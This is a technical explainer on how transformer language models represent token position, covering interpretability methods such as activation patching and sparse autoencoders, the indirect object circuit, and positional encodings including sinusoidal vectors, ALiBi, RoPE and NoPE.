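# How transformers represent sequence position and why it matters for mechanistic explanations

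## What is a mechanistic explanation, and how can it leave position out?

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from the network's internal numbers, which steps produce that prediction. The prediction depends on each token's content (what it says) and its position (where it stands in the sequence, counting from 0). For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, but their order changes the meaning. Yet many explanations of how models work cover only content, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because the method cannot represent position.

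### The parts of a transformer

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream at that position, a running total that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Attention layers, the only part of the model that moves information between positions, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that token is more likely to come next.

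Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head has four matrices, Q, K, V and O. From the residual stream xᵢ at position i it computes a query qᵢ = Qxᵢ, a key kᵢ = Kxᵢ and a value vᵢ = Vxᵢ. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

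Finally, the head takes the weighted sum of the values, applies O, and adds the result, O(Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ), to the residual stream at position i. Real models also divide the scores by a constant before the softmax. In models that generate text from left to right, a causal mask restricts both this sum and the softmax's normalizing sum, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

The letters i and j in these formulas are only labels. Suppose that in some head the query of "bites" scores 2 against the key of "dog", 1 against the key of "man" and 0 against its own key. The softmax then gives "bites" these attention weights:

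| Sentence | Causal mask | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "bites" | Weight on "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | no | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| man bites dog | no | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| dog bites man | yes | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| man bites dog | yes | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Without the mask, the head adds exactly the same vector to "bites" in both sentences, and the same is true of "dog" and "man". The MLP layer processes each vector separately, so the next layer receives the same three vectors in a different order, and so does every layer after it. Someone given the three final vectors could tell that there was a dog, a man and a bite, but not who bit whom. With the mask, the head adds a different vector to "bites" in each sentence, because "bites" draws on a different noun. Most models also have a positional encoding, which adds information about the order of tokens. GPT-2, the 2019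 OpenAI model used in much of this research, adds a position vector to each token's vector, so its residual stream mixes content and position from the start.

### Tools for explaining a model

A model's computation forms a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge joins two nodes when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. A circuit is a small part of this graph that researchers think performs one task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use the term operationally to mean a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. Researchers found the early circuits by hand, tracing effects back from the output. Automated methods now score the edges and keep the ones that matter most.

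Most of these searches rely on activation patching, which replaces an internal value with its value from another input to see what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a simple procedure. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's output replaced by the saved one, and checks how far the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. The researcher repeats this for every component. Whatever the two prompts share, such as the language and the sentence structure, stays constant, so the method traces only their difference. Patching a corrupted value into a clean run ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary, while patching a clean value into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can disagree. For example,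 if either of two heads can do the job alone, noising one of them changes nothing, but denoising either one restores the behaviour.

Faithfulness is how well a circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. To measure it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, usually by replacing each value with its average over a set of reference prompts. A common score is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers in the circuit, divided by the same difference in the full model, so a score of 1, or 100%, is a perfect match. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the score of a fixed circuit depends considerably on the details of the ablation, including whether it covers every token position or only those outside the circuit.

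A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that breaks a hidden state x into a few active features from a large dictionary, without reference to a task. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's collection of SAEs, writes the encoder as f(x) = σ(W x + b), where σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds x as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by the entries of f(x). Researchers name a feature after the texts on which it is active.

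A probe is a simpler tool: a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a review is positive, from the hidden states. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain that information in a form the probe can use. Determining whether the model also uses the information takes an intervention such as patching.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, here "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads and proposed that these carry out three steps: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and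 output the one that is left.

In the example, "Mary" is at position 1, "John" is at positions 3 and 9, and the final "to" is at position 13. At position 9, *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and record that a token has recurred. At position 13, *S-inhibition heads* (S for the subject, John) attend to position 9 and carry this record into the queries of the *name mover heads*, which reduces their attention to both occurrences of "John". The name mover heads, also at position 13, therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Part of the record concerns the position of "John" rather than the name itself.

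Induction heads also deliver the same record, through the token after the first "John". A few heads make the right answer less likely, and backup heads take over the copying when the researchers disable the main ones. When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, it kept 87% of the model's logit difference on average. Miller and colleagues found that scores for single prompts vary so widely that the circuit matches the model well overall but badly on many individual sentences.

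### Four ways of leaving position out

A position-agnostic explanation describes a component or feature as doing the same thing at every position. Researchers arrive at one in four main ways: they sum a component's importance over all positions, discard the first token, assume that a feature means the same thing wherever it occurs, or test only on prompts with a single template or length. All four make the work easier and none is wrong in itself, but researchers need to determine when each one gives a false account of the model.

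In Wang and colleagues' circuit, a node is a head at a particular token position, so a duplicate token head counts only at the second "John". Automated methods commonly add up an edge's scores over the whole prompt instead, then include the edge at every position or at none, as Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. This can exclude an edge that scores +5 at one position and −5 at another, because its total is zero even though it matters at both. It can also rank an edge that scores 0.5 at each of fourteen positions, for a total of 7, above one that scores 6 at the single position that the task depends on. Summing does no harm when a component acts at only one position, but Haklay and colleagues found that both errors occur on the indirect object task.

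Discarding the first token has a practical motive. In many models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take on enormous values at a few tokens, especially the first, and heads attend heavily to those tokens whatever their content. When an SAE trains on these vectors, much of its training goes toward reconstructing them. *Gemma Scope*, the 2024 report on Google's earlier SAE collection, therefore excludes activations from the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker, which some models place before every input, and from end-of-sequence and padding tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measures the effect of dropping position 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the middle layer, but only 3% once position 0 is removed. In Qwen-2.5-7B it still accounts for 99.7% after the removal, so dropping position 0 does not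 solve the problem in that model. Where the removal works, the resulting dictionary may describe ordinary tokens well. But it has learned nothing from a position that receives much of the attention from many heads, and explaining what those heads do requires accounting for that position.

The training data builds in the assumption that a feature means the same thing at every position. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the works that introduced the method, ran a model over web text, saved the activations at one layer and treated them as a single dataset of 5 to 50 million vectors. The Gemma Scope team shuffled its activations in buckets of about a million, and McDougall and colleagues kept that procedure. The encoder formula has no input for position, so two identical vectors get identical features whether they come from position 3 or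 position 3,000.

This doesn't necessarily discard position, because the vector itself carries traces of it, and an SAE can in principle devote features to them. The greater risk is in how people interpret the features. A feature labeled "the name John" might be active at both Johns in the example sentence, even though the circuit finds the first John and records that finding at the second. Probes can also obscure differences between positions. Delisle and Tan average features over up to 64 tokens before fitting probes for sentiment and news topic. That is reasonable for a property of the whole text, but it would be a poor way to study something that happens at one token.

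Testing on a single template is the hardest of the four to notice, because the results look clean. The usual dataset for the Greater-Than task, with prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", uses one template with a fixed number of tokens. Indirect object prompts vary more, but Wang and colleagues drew theirs from only 15 templates, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) still relies on fixed sentences that open with "Then," and two names joined by "and", so the names are always at positions 2 and 4. A head that attends to position 4 regardless of what is there will behave like one that attends to the second name. Swapping the names does not distinguish these heads, so the test needs openings of different lengths.

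Even the order of the names changes what happens inside GPT-2. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and grouped the circuits by similarity. The circuits formed two clean clusters, one for prompts in which the indirect object comes first and one for prompts in which it comes second. The same name mover head appears in both, but it responds to different signals. When the indirect object comes second, the head responds to a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the labels describe vaguer cues about parallel structure. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits group by surface wording instead. Such labels are suggestive at best, and a difference between circuits is weak evidence by itself that the computation differs.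 Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, using tokens of different frequency, and found that circuits with different edges between components did the same computation. Their comparison ignored token position. Franco and colleagues' case is somewhat stronger because they compared the signals as well as the edges.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, lengthened the prompt by inserting "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift of a drink. Both names then occur twice, so the three-step procedure should no longer yield an answer. GPT-2 still favours the right name, though its logit difference falls from 3.48 to 2.12. The published circuit, run alone, scores 2.72, which is higher than the full model it is supposed to explain. With a third "Mary", the model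 drops to 1.23 while the circuit rises to 3.17, a faithfulness of 2.59, where 1 would mean the circuit matched the model.

This happens because the circuit includes a path into the duplicate token heads from the second "John" only. The ablation therefore cuts off the repeated "Mary", and the remaining heads can hardly suppress the wrong name. On the original template this does no harm, because no other name recurs. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer prompts, they recovered every head of the old one, with 92% and 85% overlap in edges, and the added edges came from further input tokens. So the original explanation had the right heads, and its description of what each one does largely held up, but it was incomplete about which positions feed them. No prompt from the original template could have revealed that gap.

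Patching can also miss position when the clean and corrupted prompts line up token for token. Heimersheim and Nanda show that what a test can detect depends on the choice of corruption. Suppose the clean prompt has "John and Mary" followed by a second "John". Changing it to "Mary and John" followed by "Mary" changes the answer but keeps it in second place, so patching traces the name and not its position. Keeping "John and Mary" but repeating "Mary" changes both. Miller and colleagues give an extreme case, a tiny transformer built by hand to compute what share of the characters so far are x's. The model uses only the positional encoding from one of its edges. Replacing that edge's value with its value from another prompt has no effect, because the positional encoding is the same in both, so the edge is left out of the circuit. Setting the value to zero makes the model fail, so the edge is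 included. Both results are correct, but working out position is part of the task only in the second test.

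## How is position put into a transformer?

A designer can build position into each token's initial vector, into the attention scores, or into the queries and keys before the model compares them. Li (2026) groups the main schemes this way in *Position Encoding in Transformers*. The choice affects how attention can use position and determines where a researcher has to look for it.

### Adding a vector for each position

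Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer with a positional encoding that adds a fixed vector pᵢ to the content vector cᵢ of the token at position i. The residual stream therefore starts as xᵢ = cᵢ + pᵢ. The coordinates of pᵢ come in pairs:

(sin(iθₘ), cos(iθₘ)), with θₘ = 10000^(−2m/d)

Here d is the number of coordinates and m is the index of each pair, starting from 0. Each pair acts like a clock hand that turns θₘ radians per token. Eight coordinates give four hands, which turn 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. In a real model, the fastest hand completes a full turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 63,000. Nearby positions differ mostly in the fast hands, while distant positions also differ in the slow ones.

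Moving k places along the sequence turns each hand by the same angle wherever the move starts. Vaswani and colleagues chose the function for this reason, expecting that it would help the model learn to attend by distance. The dot product of two position vectors also depends only on the distance between them:

pᵢ·pⱼ = Σₘ cos((i − j)θₘ)

The survey *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) lists this as one of the scheme's useful properties. However, attention never computes this dot product directly. The matrices Q and K transform the vectors first, so training determines whether any clean dependence on distance remains.

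A model can instead learn its position vectors and store one for each position in a table, as GPT-2 and GPT-3 do. Vaswani and colleagues tried both learned and sine-based vectors on translation and got nearly identical results. A learned table has no vectors for positions past its last row, and nothing forces neighboring positions, such as 136 and 137, to have similar vectors. The sine formula gives a vector for any position, but as Li points out, that doesn't mean a model can handle positions beyond those in its training data.

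### The four terms of an attention score

When the residual stream is a sum of content and position, so are the queries and keys, and their dot product multiplies out into four terms:

qᵢ·kⱼ = Q(cᵢ + pᵢ)·K(cⱼ + pⱼ)
= Qcᵢ·Kcⱼ + Qcᵢ·Kpⱼ + Qpᵢ·Kcⱼ + Qpᵢ·Kpⱼ

Suppose that in "dog bites man" the token "bites", at position 1, attends to "dog", at position 0. The content–content term measures how well the two words match, regardless of their positions. The content–position term measures how strongly the word "bites" tends to attend to position 0, whatever word is there, and the position–content term measures how strongly a token at position 1 tends to attend to the word "dog". The position–position term measures how strongly a token at position 1 tends to attend to position 0, whatever the two words are. A head attends by position if this last term dominates, and by meaning if the content–content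 term does.

The split is exact in the first layer, where both parts are known, but later layers transform and mix them. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the split to every layer, but as a way of analysing the model rather than a fact about how the model stores information.

Other schemes keep some of these terms and replace position with distance. In 2018 Peter Shaw and colleagues added a learned vector for the distance j − i to each key, so the score became qᵢ·(kⱼ + aⱼ₋ᵢ). This has a content–content term and a term for how strongly the query's content favours a given distance. Transformer-XL, a 2019 model that carries hidden states over from one segment of text to the next, has a version of all four terms:

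qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·WRᵢ₋ⱼ + u·kⱼ + v·WRᵢ₋ⱼ

The vector Rᵢ₋ⱼ encodes the distance, W is a learned matrix, and the learned vectors u and v replace the query's position. Both vectors are the same at every query position, because a position number from an old segment would be ambiguous in a new one.

T5, a Google model from 2020, represents position by adding a single number to each attention score. Each head learns a bias b for each range of distances, with narrow ranges for nearby tokens and wide ones for distant tokens, and the score is qᵢ·kⱼ + b. ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which the BLOOM model uses, instead subtracts m(i − j) from qᵢ·kⱼ, where m is a slope that differs between heads and is fixed rather than learned. Since the softmax exponentiates the scores, a bias of −1 multiplies a token's weight by about 0.37 before normalization, whatever the token is.

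### Rotating the queries and keys

RoPE, which Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed in 2021, splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair m by the angle iθₘ, where i is the token's position. It adds nothing to the residual stream or to the score. The rates θₘ follow the same formula as in the sinusoidal scheme, with d now the number of coordinates in one head. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) calls RoPE the de facto scheme in today's transformer language models.

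To see why only distance matters, take a single pair and write R(α) for a rotation by the angle α. The score is the dot product of the rotated query and the rotated key:

(R(iθ)qᵢ)·(R(jθ)kⱼ) = qᵢᵀ R(iθ)ᵀ R(jθ) kⱼ
= qᵢᵀ R(−iθ) R(jθ) kⱼ
= qᵢᵀ R((j − i)θ) kⱼ

The second line holds because transposing a rotation reverses it, and the third because the angles of successive rotations add. The positions i and j now appear only as a difference. The full score is the sum of this expression over all pairs, each with its own θₘ.

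For example, let the query and the key both be (1, 0), with the query at position 5 and the key at position 3. After rotation they are (cos 5θ, sin 5θ) and (cos 3θ, sin 3θ), and their dot product is cos 5θ cos 3θ + sin 5θ sin 3θ = cos 2θ. At positions 105 and 103 the vectors point in different directions, but the angle between them is still 2θ, so the score is the same. With θ = 1, the fastest rate, the score is about −0.42. With θ = 0.0001, roughly the slowest, it is 0.99999998, and it is still above 0.99 at a distance of 1,000 tokens.

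The derivation does not cover where the queries and keys come from. If the residual stream carries traces of absolute position, for instance because of the causal mask, those traces can still affect the attention score.

In general, a pair contributes |q||k| cos(φ + (i − j)θ), where φ is the angle from the key to the query before rotation. Content determines the two lengths and φ, and distance shifts the angle. If θ = 1 and the query starts one radian behind the key, the contribution is largest at a distance of one token. A head can use this to attend to the previous token. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* that for any query and any distance there is a key for which attention peaks at that distance.

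A model with RoPE can learn to attend mostly to recent tokens, but unlike ALiBi, RoPE doesn't impose this. This undercuts the common explanation that RoPE works because it makes attention fade with distance. Barbero and colleagues found that attention scores do tend to fade with distance when every query and key is the same all-ones vector. But when they drew queries and keys at random from a normal distribution, the expected score was zero at every distance.

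A single pair can also make different distances hard to distinguish. At θ = 1, distances of 0 and 44 tokens look almost the same because 44 radians is very nearly seven full turns, but the rotations of the slower pairs differ between them. Jerad and colleagues showed that standard RoPE rotations never repeat exactly, and tested the consequences by training transformers on simple artificial languages. One task was to recognize strings of even length. Models with specially built rotations that do repeat kept working on strings longer than those in training, but models with standard RoPE did not, whichever rates the researchers tried.

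### Why RoPE multiplies where other schemes add

Gu and colleagues divide the schemes into additive and multiplicative ones. Absolute position vectors and biases are additive: the model adds the vectors before the dot product, which then expands into a sum, and adds the biases after it. RoPE is multiplicative. It rotates the whole query and the whole key, so the rotation is part of every term of the product and no term depends only on distance.

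| Scheme | Score before the softmax | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal or learned vectors | Q(cᵢ + pᵢ)·K(cⱼ + pⱼ) | All four terms |
| Shaw and colleagues | qᵢ·(kⱼ + aⱼ₋ᵢ) | Content–content, content–distance |
| Transformer-XL | qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·WRᵢ₋ⱼ + u·kⱼ + v·WRᵢ₋ⱼ | All four, with distance for position |
| T5 | qᵢ·kⱼ + b | Content–content, learned distance bias |
| ALiBi | qᵢ·kⱼ − m(i − j) | Content–content, fixed distance bias |
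| RoPE | Σₘ qᵢᵀR((j − i)θₘ)kⱼ | Content–content, rotated by distance |
| NoPE | qᵢ·kⱼ | Content–content |

Every row except the first leaves out any position information that the residual stream carries. If the stream does carry some, RoPE also rotates the terms that contain it. Gu and colleagues write RoPE's effect as one matrix of distance factors that multiplies all four terms. This is a simplification, because each pair of coordinates rotates at its own rate, so the exact score has a separate factor for each pair.

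Suppose a query scores 1 with key A and −1 with key B before any positional encoding. The table compares the scores under ALiBi with a slope of 0.5 and under one RoPE pair with θ = 1.

| Distance | ALiBi, key A | ALiBi, key B | RoPE, key A | RoPE, key B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.99 | 0.99 |

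Under ALiBi, A scores 2 higher than B at every distance. Under RoPE, A scores higher at distances 0 and 1, and B scores higher at 2 and 3. So RoPE lets a head attend more to one kind of token nearby and to another kind further away, which a bias that ignores content cannot do.

Gu and colleagues tested whether this matters by training six-layer transformers to find two trigger words in a random sequence by their content and report the distance between them. RoPE reached 92.6% accuracy and absolute vectors came second. ALiBi did poorly, and both the T5-style bias and NoPE failed, with NoPE at 3.5%. On a second task, counting trigger words wherever they occurred, RoPE scored 69.4% and NoPE 77.7%. These are tiny models trained on artificial data, so the exact ranking may not carry over to language, but the results on the first task are what the algebra predicts.

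The researchers also tried multi-head latent attention (MLA), the design used in DeepSeek-V3, which rotates some coordinates of each query and key and leaves the rest unrotated. It scored 88.3% on the distance task and 97.4% on counting. Such a head can use the unrotated coordinates to match content without interference from distance, and the rotated ones when distance matters.

### How fast should the pairs rotate?

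The number 10,000 in the formula for θₘ is called the base. Developers choose the base, and recent models use larger values to slow the rotations. Llama 3 uses 500,000 and Qwen3 uses a million. Developers also change the rotation rates after training so that a model can handle longer texts. The simplest method, position interpolation, divides every position by a factor s. With s = 4, tokens four places apart are separated by the angle that used to separate neighbours. This keeps the angles within the range used in training but makes neighbours harder to tell apart.

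A variant called Dynamic NTK slows every pair except the fastest once the prompt exceeds the training length, by an amount that depends on the prompt's length. The same two tokens at the same distance can therefore get different scores in a short prompt and a long one. Someone who studied a head using only short prompts could not detect this.

Barbero and colleagues proposed p-RoPE, which stops the slowest pairs from rotating. In standard RoPE, these pairs barely rotate over short distances, and the authors argue that models use them mainly to match content. Over a long text, though, even a slow rotation adds up and disturbs the match. In their 2-billion-parameter models, removing some of the slow rotations improved performance.

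*LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) learns the rates during training instead. It multiplies each θₘ by a learned factor exp(αₘ) that all heads and layers share, which adds only 32 parameters to the model. Every αₘ starts at 0, so the model begins as ordinary RoPE. LeRoPE had a lower loss than RoPE and p-RoPE at every model size tested, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. At the largest size, RoPE would need 3.4% more computation to match LeRoPE's loss.

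In LeRoPE, training left the rotation rates of the fast pairs close to their RoPE values and drove those of the slow pairs almost to zero, much as p-RoPE does by hand. One pair in between became the main representation of distance. It completes a full turn in about 2.2 times the training length, and within the training length it lowers the scores of other tokens by an amount that depends almost purely on distance. Ordinary RoPE models of the same size had no such pair and spread the effect weakly over several. Beyond the training length, LeRoPE's dominant pair begins to raise scores instead, so without correction LeRoPE breaks down on long texts faster than RoPE does.

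The rates themselves account for much of the improvement, but not all of it. When Karypis and colleagues trained a new 217-million-parameter model with the learned rates frozen from the start, it kept 63.6% of the gain, compared with 10.4% for p-RoPE. LeRoPE did better in all three repeated runs at this size. The larger models were each trained once, all on the same web-text dataset and with far less training than commercial models get, so the 3.4% is a rough figure.

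### What current models use

Open models largely settled on RoPE after 2022, and many have since begun to restrict where they apply it. The table draws on Li's survey of published reports and configurations up to August 2026 and on a comparison of open models in *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026). A local layer lets each token attend only to a window of recent tokens, and a global layer lets it attend to all earlier ones.

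| Model | Positional encoding |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-3 | Learned vectors |
| BLOOM | ALiBi |
| Llama 3, Qwen3 | RoPE in every layer |
| DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 | RoPE on part of each query and key |
| Gemma 3 | RoPE in every layer, slower in global layers |
| Gemma 4 | RoPE in local layers, p-RoPE in global layers |
| Command R7B | RoPE in local layers, NoPE in global layers |
| SmolLM3 | RoPE in three layers out of four, NoPE in the fourth |
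| Kimi K3 | NoPE, with order supplied by other layers |

Li lists GPT-4 and Qwen3.8-Max as undisclosed, and warns against guessing a model's encoding from its predecessors.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is the first frontier-level model to use NoPE in every layer, as far as Raschka knows (*Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). It has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 24 use global attention. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of the text and lets older material fade, so they are sensitive to order without any positional encoding.

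*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses overlap to explain how a global NoPE layer tells near tokens from far ones. Suppose a local layer averages the last 64 tokens at each position. The averages at neighbouring positions share 63 tokens, those two positions apart share 62, and so on until nothing overlaps. If the tokens are unrelated, the similarity between two outputs is about 1 − d/w at distance d with a window of w, and zero once d reaches w. The local layer adds these outputs to the residual stream, where a later global head can favour tokens whose vectors resemble the current token's, which in effect means favouring recent tokens.

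A global layer that averages everything so far can't produce such a clear signal. At position 1,000, 99% of the tokens it averages were also in the average ten positions earlier, and the two outputs have a similarity of about 0.995. Dawes and colleagues found the predicted pattern from local layers in models of up to 350 million parameters, both in the residual stream and in the scores of the NoPE layers. The pattern was present before training and grew stronger during it, which suggests that the models learn to use it.

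*Physics of Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It added "Canon" layers, which mix information between nearby tokens, to models with RoPE and models with no positional encoding (NoPE). The NoPE models scored close to zero on the synthetic tasks without Canon layers, but adding the layers brought them level with the RoPE models. Models that applied RoPE to only a quarter of the coordinates did better than models with full RoPE or NoPE.

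These designs also change how models retrieve information. Enouen and Galhotra tested 22 open models on retrieving an item from a list in the prompt. Of three strategies, finding the item by its place in the list was the most common in all thirteen models with uniform RoPE, and in none of the nine that vary the encoding between layers. Earlier studies of these strategies examined only models with uniform RoPE, so their conclusions may not hold for newer designs.

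### What is left for a researcher to find

When a model uses absolute position vectors, researchers can look for position in the residual stream. Gu and colleagues tested whether their models relied on it by removing the position vectors at each layer and comparing the damage with that from removing random vectors of the same length. In the model with only absolute vectors, removing the position vectors did more harm at every layer. In a model trained with both absolute vectors and RoPE, the difference disappeared after layer 2, even though this model also received absolute vectors at the input.

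Gu and colleagues conclude that RoPE moves positional information out of the hidden states and into the parameters that produce queries and keys. The experiment supports the narrower claim that later layers stopped depending on the vectors added at the start. Those layers could still have depended on position in some other form. But the experiment does show that a search for position vectors could find none in a model that uses position well.

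In a RoPE model, the encoding itself acts only inside attention. Most implementations don't rotate the value vectors, so a token's distance affects how much weight a head gives it but not the information the head copies from it. Evidence of how the model uses position is therefore in the attention scores, and it may be concentrated in very few heads. In Gu and colleagues' RoPE model, disabling a single head in the first layer cut accuracy on the distance task by about 60%, while disabling any other head did almost nothing. With MLA, the computation was spread across heads, and no single head was indispensable.

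The difference also affects activation patching. A researcher might copy a residual stream vector from position 3 of one prompt to position 30 of another. In GPT-2, the copied vector can include the position embedding for position 3 along with the content. In a RoPE model, the next attention layer computes a query and key from the copied vector and rotates them for position 30, so the patch can transfer mostly content.

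Models that combine local layers with global NoPE layers are harder still to examine, because the signal Dawes and colleagues describe is a similarity between hidden states, and a probe that reads one hidden state at a time would miss it. They cite earlier work in which probes could read absolute position from models with only global NoPE layers, but not from these hybrids.

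## How do models know absolute position when the encoding gives only distance?

RoPE gives attention only the distance between two tokens, and a NoPE model gets no information about order at its input. Yet probes can recover absolute position from the hidden states of NoPE models, and attention in RoPE models varies with absolute position in ways that distance doesn't explain. Much of this information comes from the causal mask, which lets each token attend to a different number of tokens.

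### Position in models with no encoding

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares NoPE models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with models trained with a positional encoding. The largest NoPE model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 13.10, against 13.05 with learned position vectors, 12.93 with sinusoidal ones and 12.51 with ALiBi. NoPE was always slightly worse, but its gap to ALiBi shrank from 2.21 at 125 million parameters to 0.59 at 1.3 billion.

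Haviv and colleagues then trained a probe on each layer to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. In the NoPE model, the probe started at chance, improved within four layers, and by the middle of the model did about as well as on the model with learned position vectors. It was most accurate near the start of the sequence and less precise further on. When they shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, the model's loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model relies on word order, but not that it needs absolute position, because shuffling would also hurt a model that tracked only which tokens were near each other.

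A comparison with masked language models points to the causal mask as the source of position information. Masked language models fill in blanks using the tokens on both sides, so they have no causal mask. Haviv and colleagues trained one without a positional encoding, and it had a perplexity of 147, compared with about 4 for the same design with any of the three encodings. They conjectured that the mask lets a causal model work out how many tokens come before each one. In 2023 Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that causal language models can do without a positional encoding.

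Such counting could work with a simple head that gives every token the same score and copies a distinctive vector from position 0. A token at position i attends to i + 1 tokens, including itself, so the head adds 1/(i + 1) of that vector to the token's residual stream, which is a half at position 1 and a tenth at position 9. An MLP layer could work out i from that amount. But the difference between neighboring positions quickly becomes tiny. The share falls from 0.100 to 0.091 between positions 9 and 10, but only from 0.001 to 0.000999 between positions 999 and 1,000, which fits the probe's loss of precision.

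### Nearby tokens end up with similar vectors

Averaging also leaves two other traces of position. Suppose a layer replaces each token's vector with the average of all vectors so far, and that the original vectors have length 1 and are unrelated to each other. The average at position i then has length 1/√(i + 1), so later tokens have shorter vectors. The cosine similarity between the averages at positions i and j, with i before j, is

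√((i + 1)/(j + 1))

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Here it is 0.89 between positions 3 and 4 but 0.63 between positions 3 and 9, because of the same kind of overlap that Dawes and colleagues describe for local layers.

In 2023 Chi and colleagues proposed that NoPE models store position in the shrinking spread of each vector's coordinates, which is essentially its length. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, argued that similarity between vectors is the better candidate. They trained six-layer NoPE models on four tasks: adding numbers, reversing a string of digits, finding a digit's place in a string, and describing how a string had been reordered. For each token they took pairs of earlier tokens and counted how often the closer one had the more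 similar vector, which would happen about half the time by chance.

In untrained models the score jumped from 0.48 for the token vectors to 0.98 after the first layer and stayed there. In trained models it rose from 0.54 to 0.89 after one layer, reached 0.98 after three, and fell to 0.82 by the last. When Zuo and colleagues applied the same score to the vectors' lengths, the trained models scored much lower, and in one example the order was reversed in the last layer. Training can evidently disrupt the lengths while leaving most of the similarity pattern intact. But the inputs were only about 9 to 22 tokens long, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers initialized the models with unusually large weights. Although the pattern could reveal position, its presence doesn't prove that the model uses it.

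Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Behind RoPE* that the mask can also make attention scores depend on position, even without trained parameters, and that these scores tend to favour nearby tokens. A RoPE model therefore gets information about order from both its mask and its encoding.

### Two sources in models with RoPE

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, identify two ways in which absolute position enters a RoPE model. One is the sum at the bottom of the softmax. Suppose a head's score depends only on distance, so that the score between positions i and j is f(i − j). The attention weight is then

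aᵢⱼ = exp(f(i − j)) / Zᵢ, with Zᵢ = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i))

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator Zᵢ has i + 1 terms, so it depends on the query's position. If all the scores are equal, each weight is 1/(i + 1), as in the counting example, which gives 1/2 at position 1 and 1/100 at position 99.

How far into the sequence this signal lasts depends on f. If the score falls by 0.5 with each step back, a token's attention weight on itself is 0.62 at position 1 and 0.396 at position 9, and it levels off at 0.393 further on. This happens because distant tokens add so little to Zᵢ that it soon almost stops growing. In a head that favours recent tokens, the signal therefore differs between early positions but is almost identical at later ones. A head that spreads its attention evenly keeps some signal for longer.

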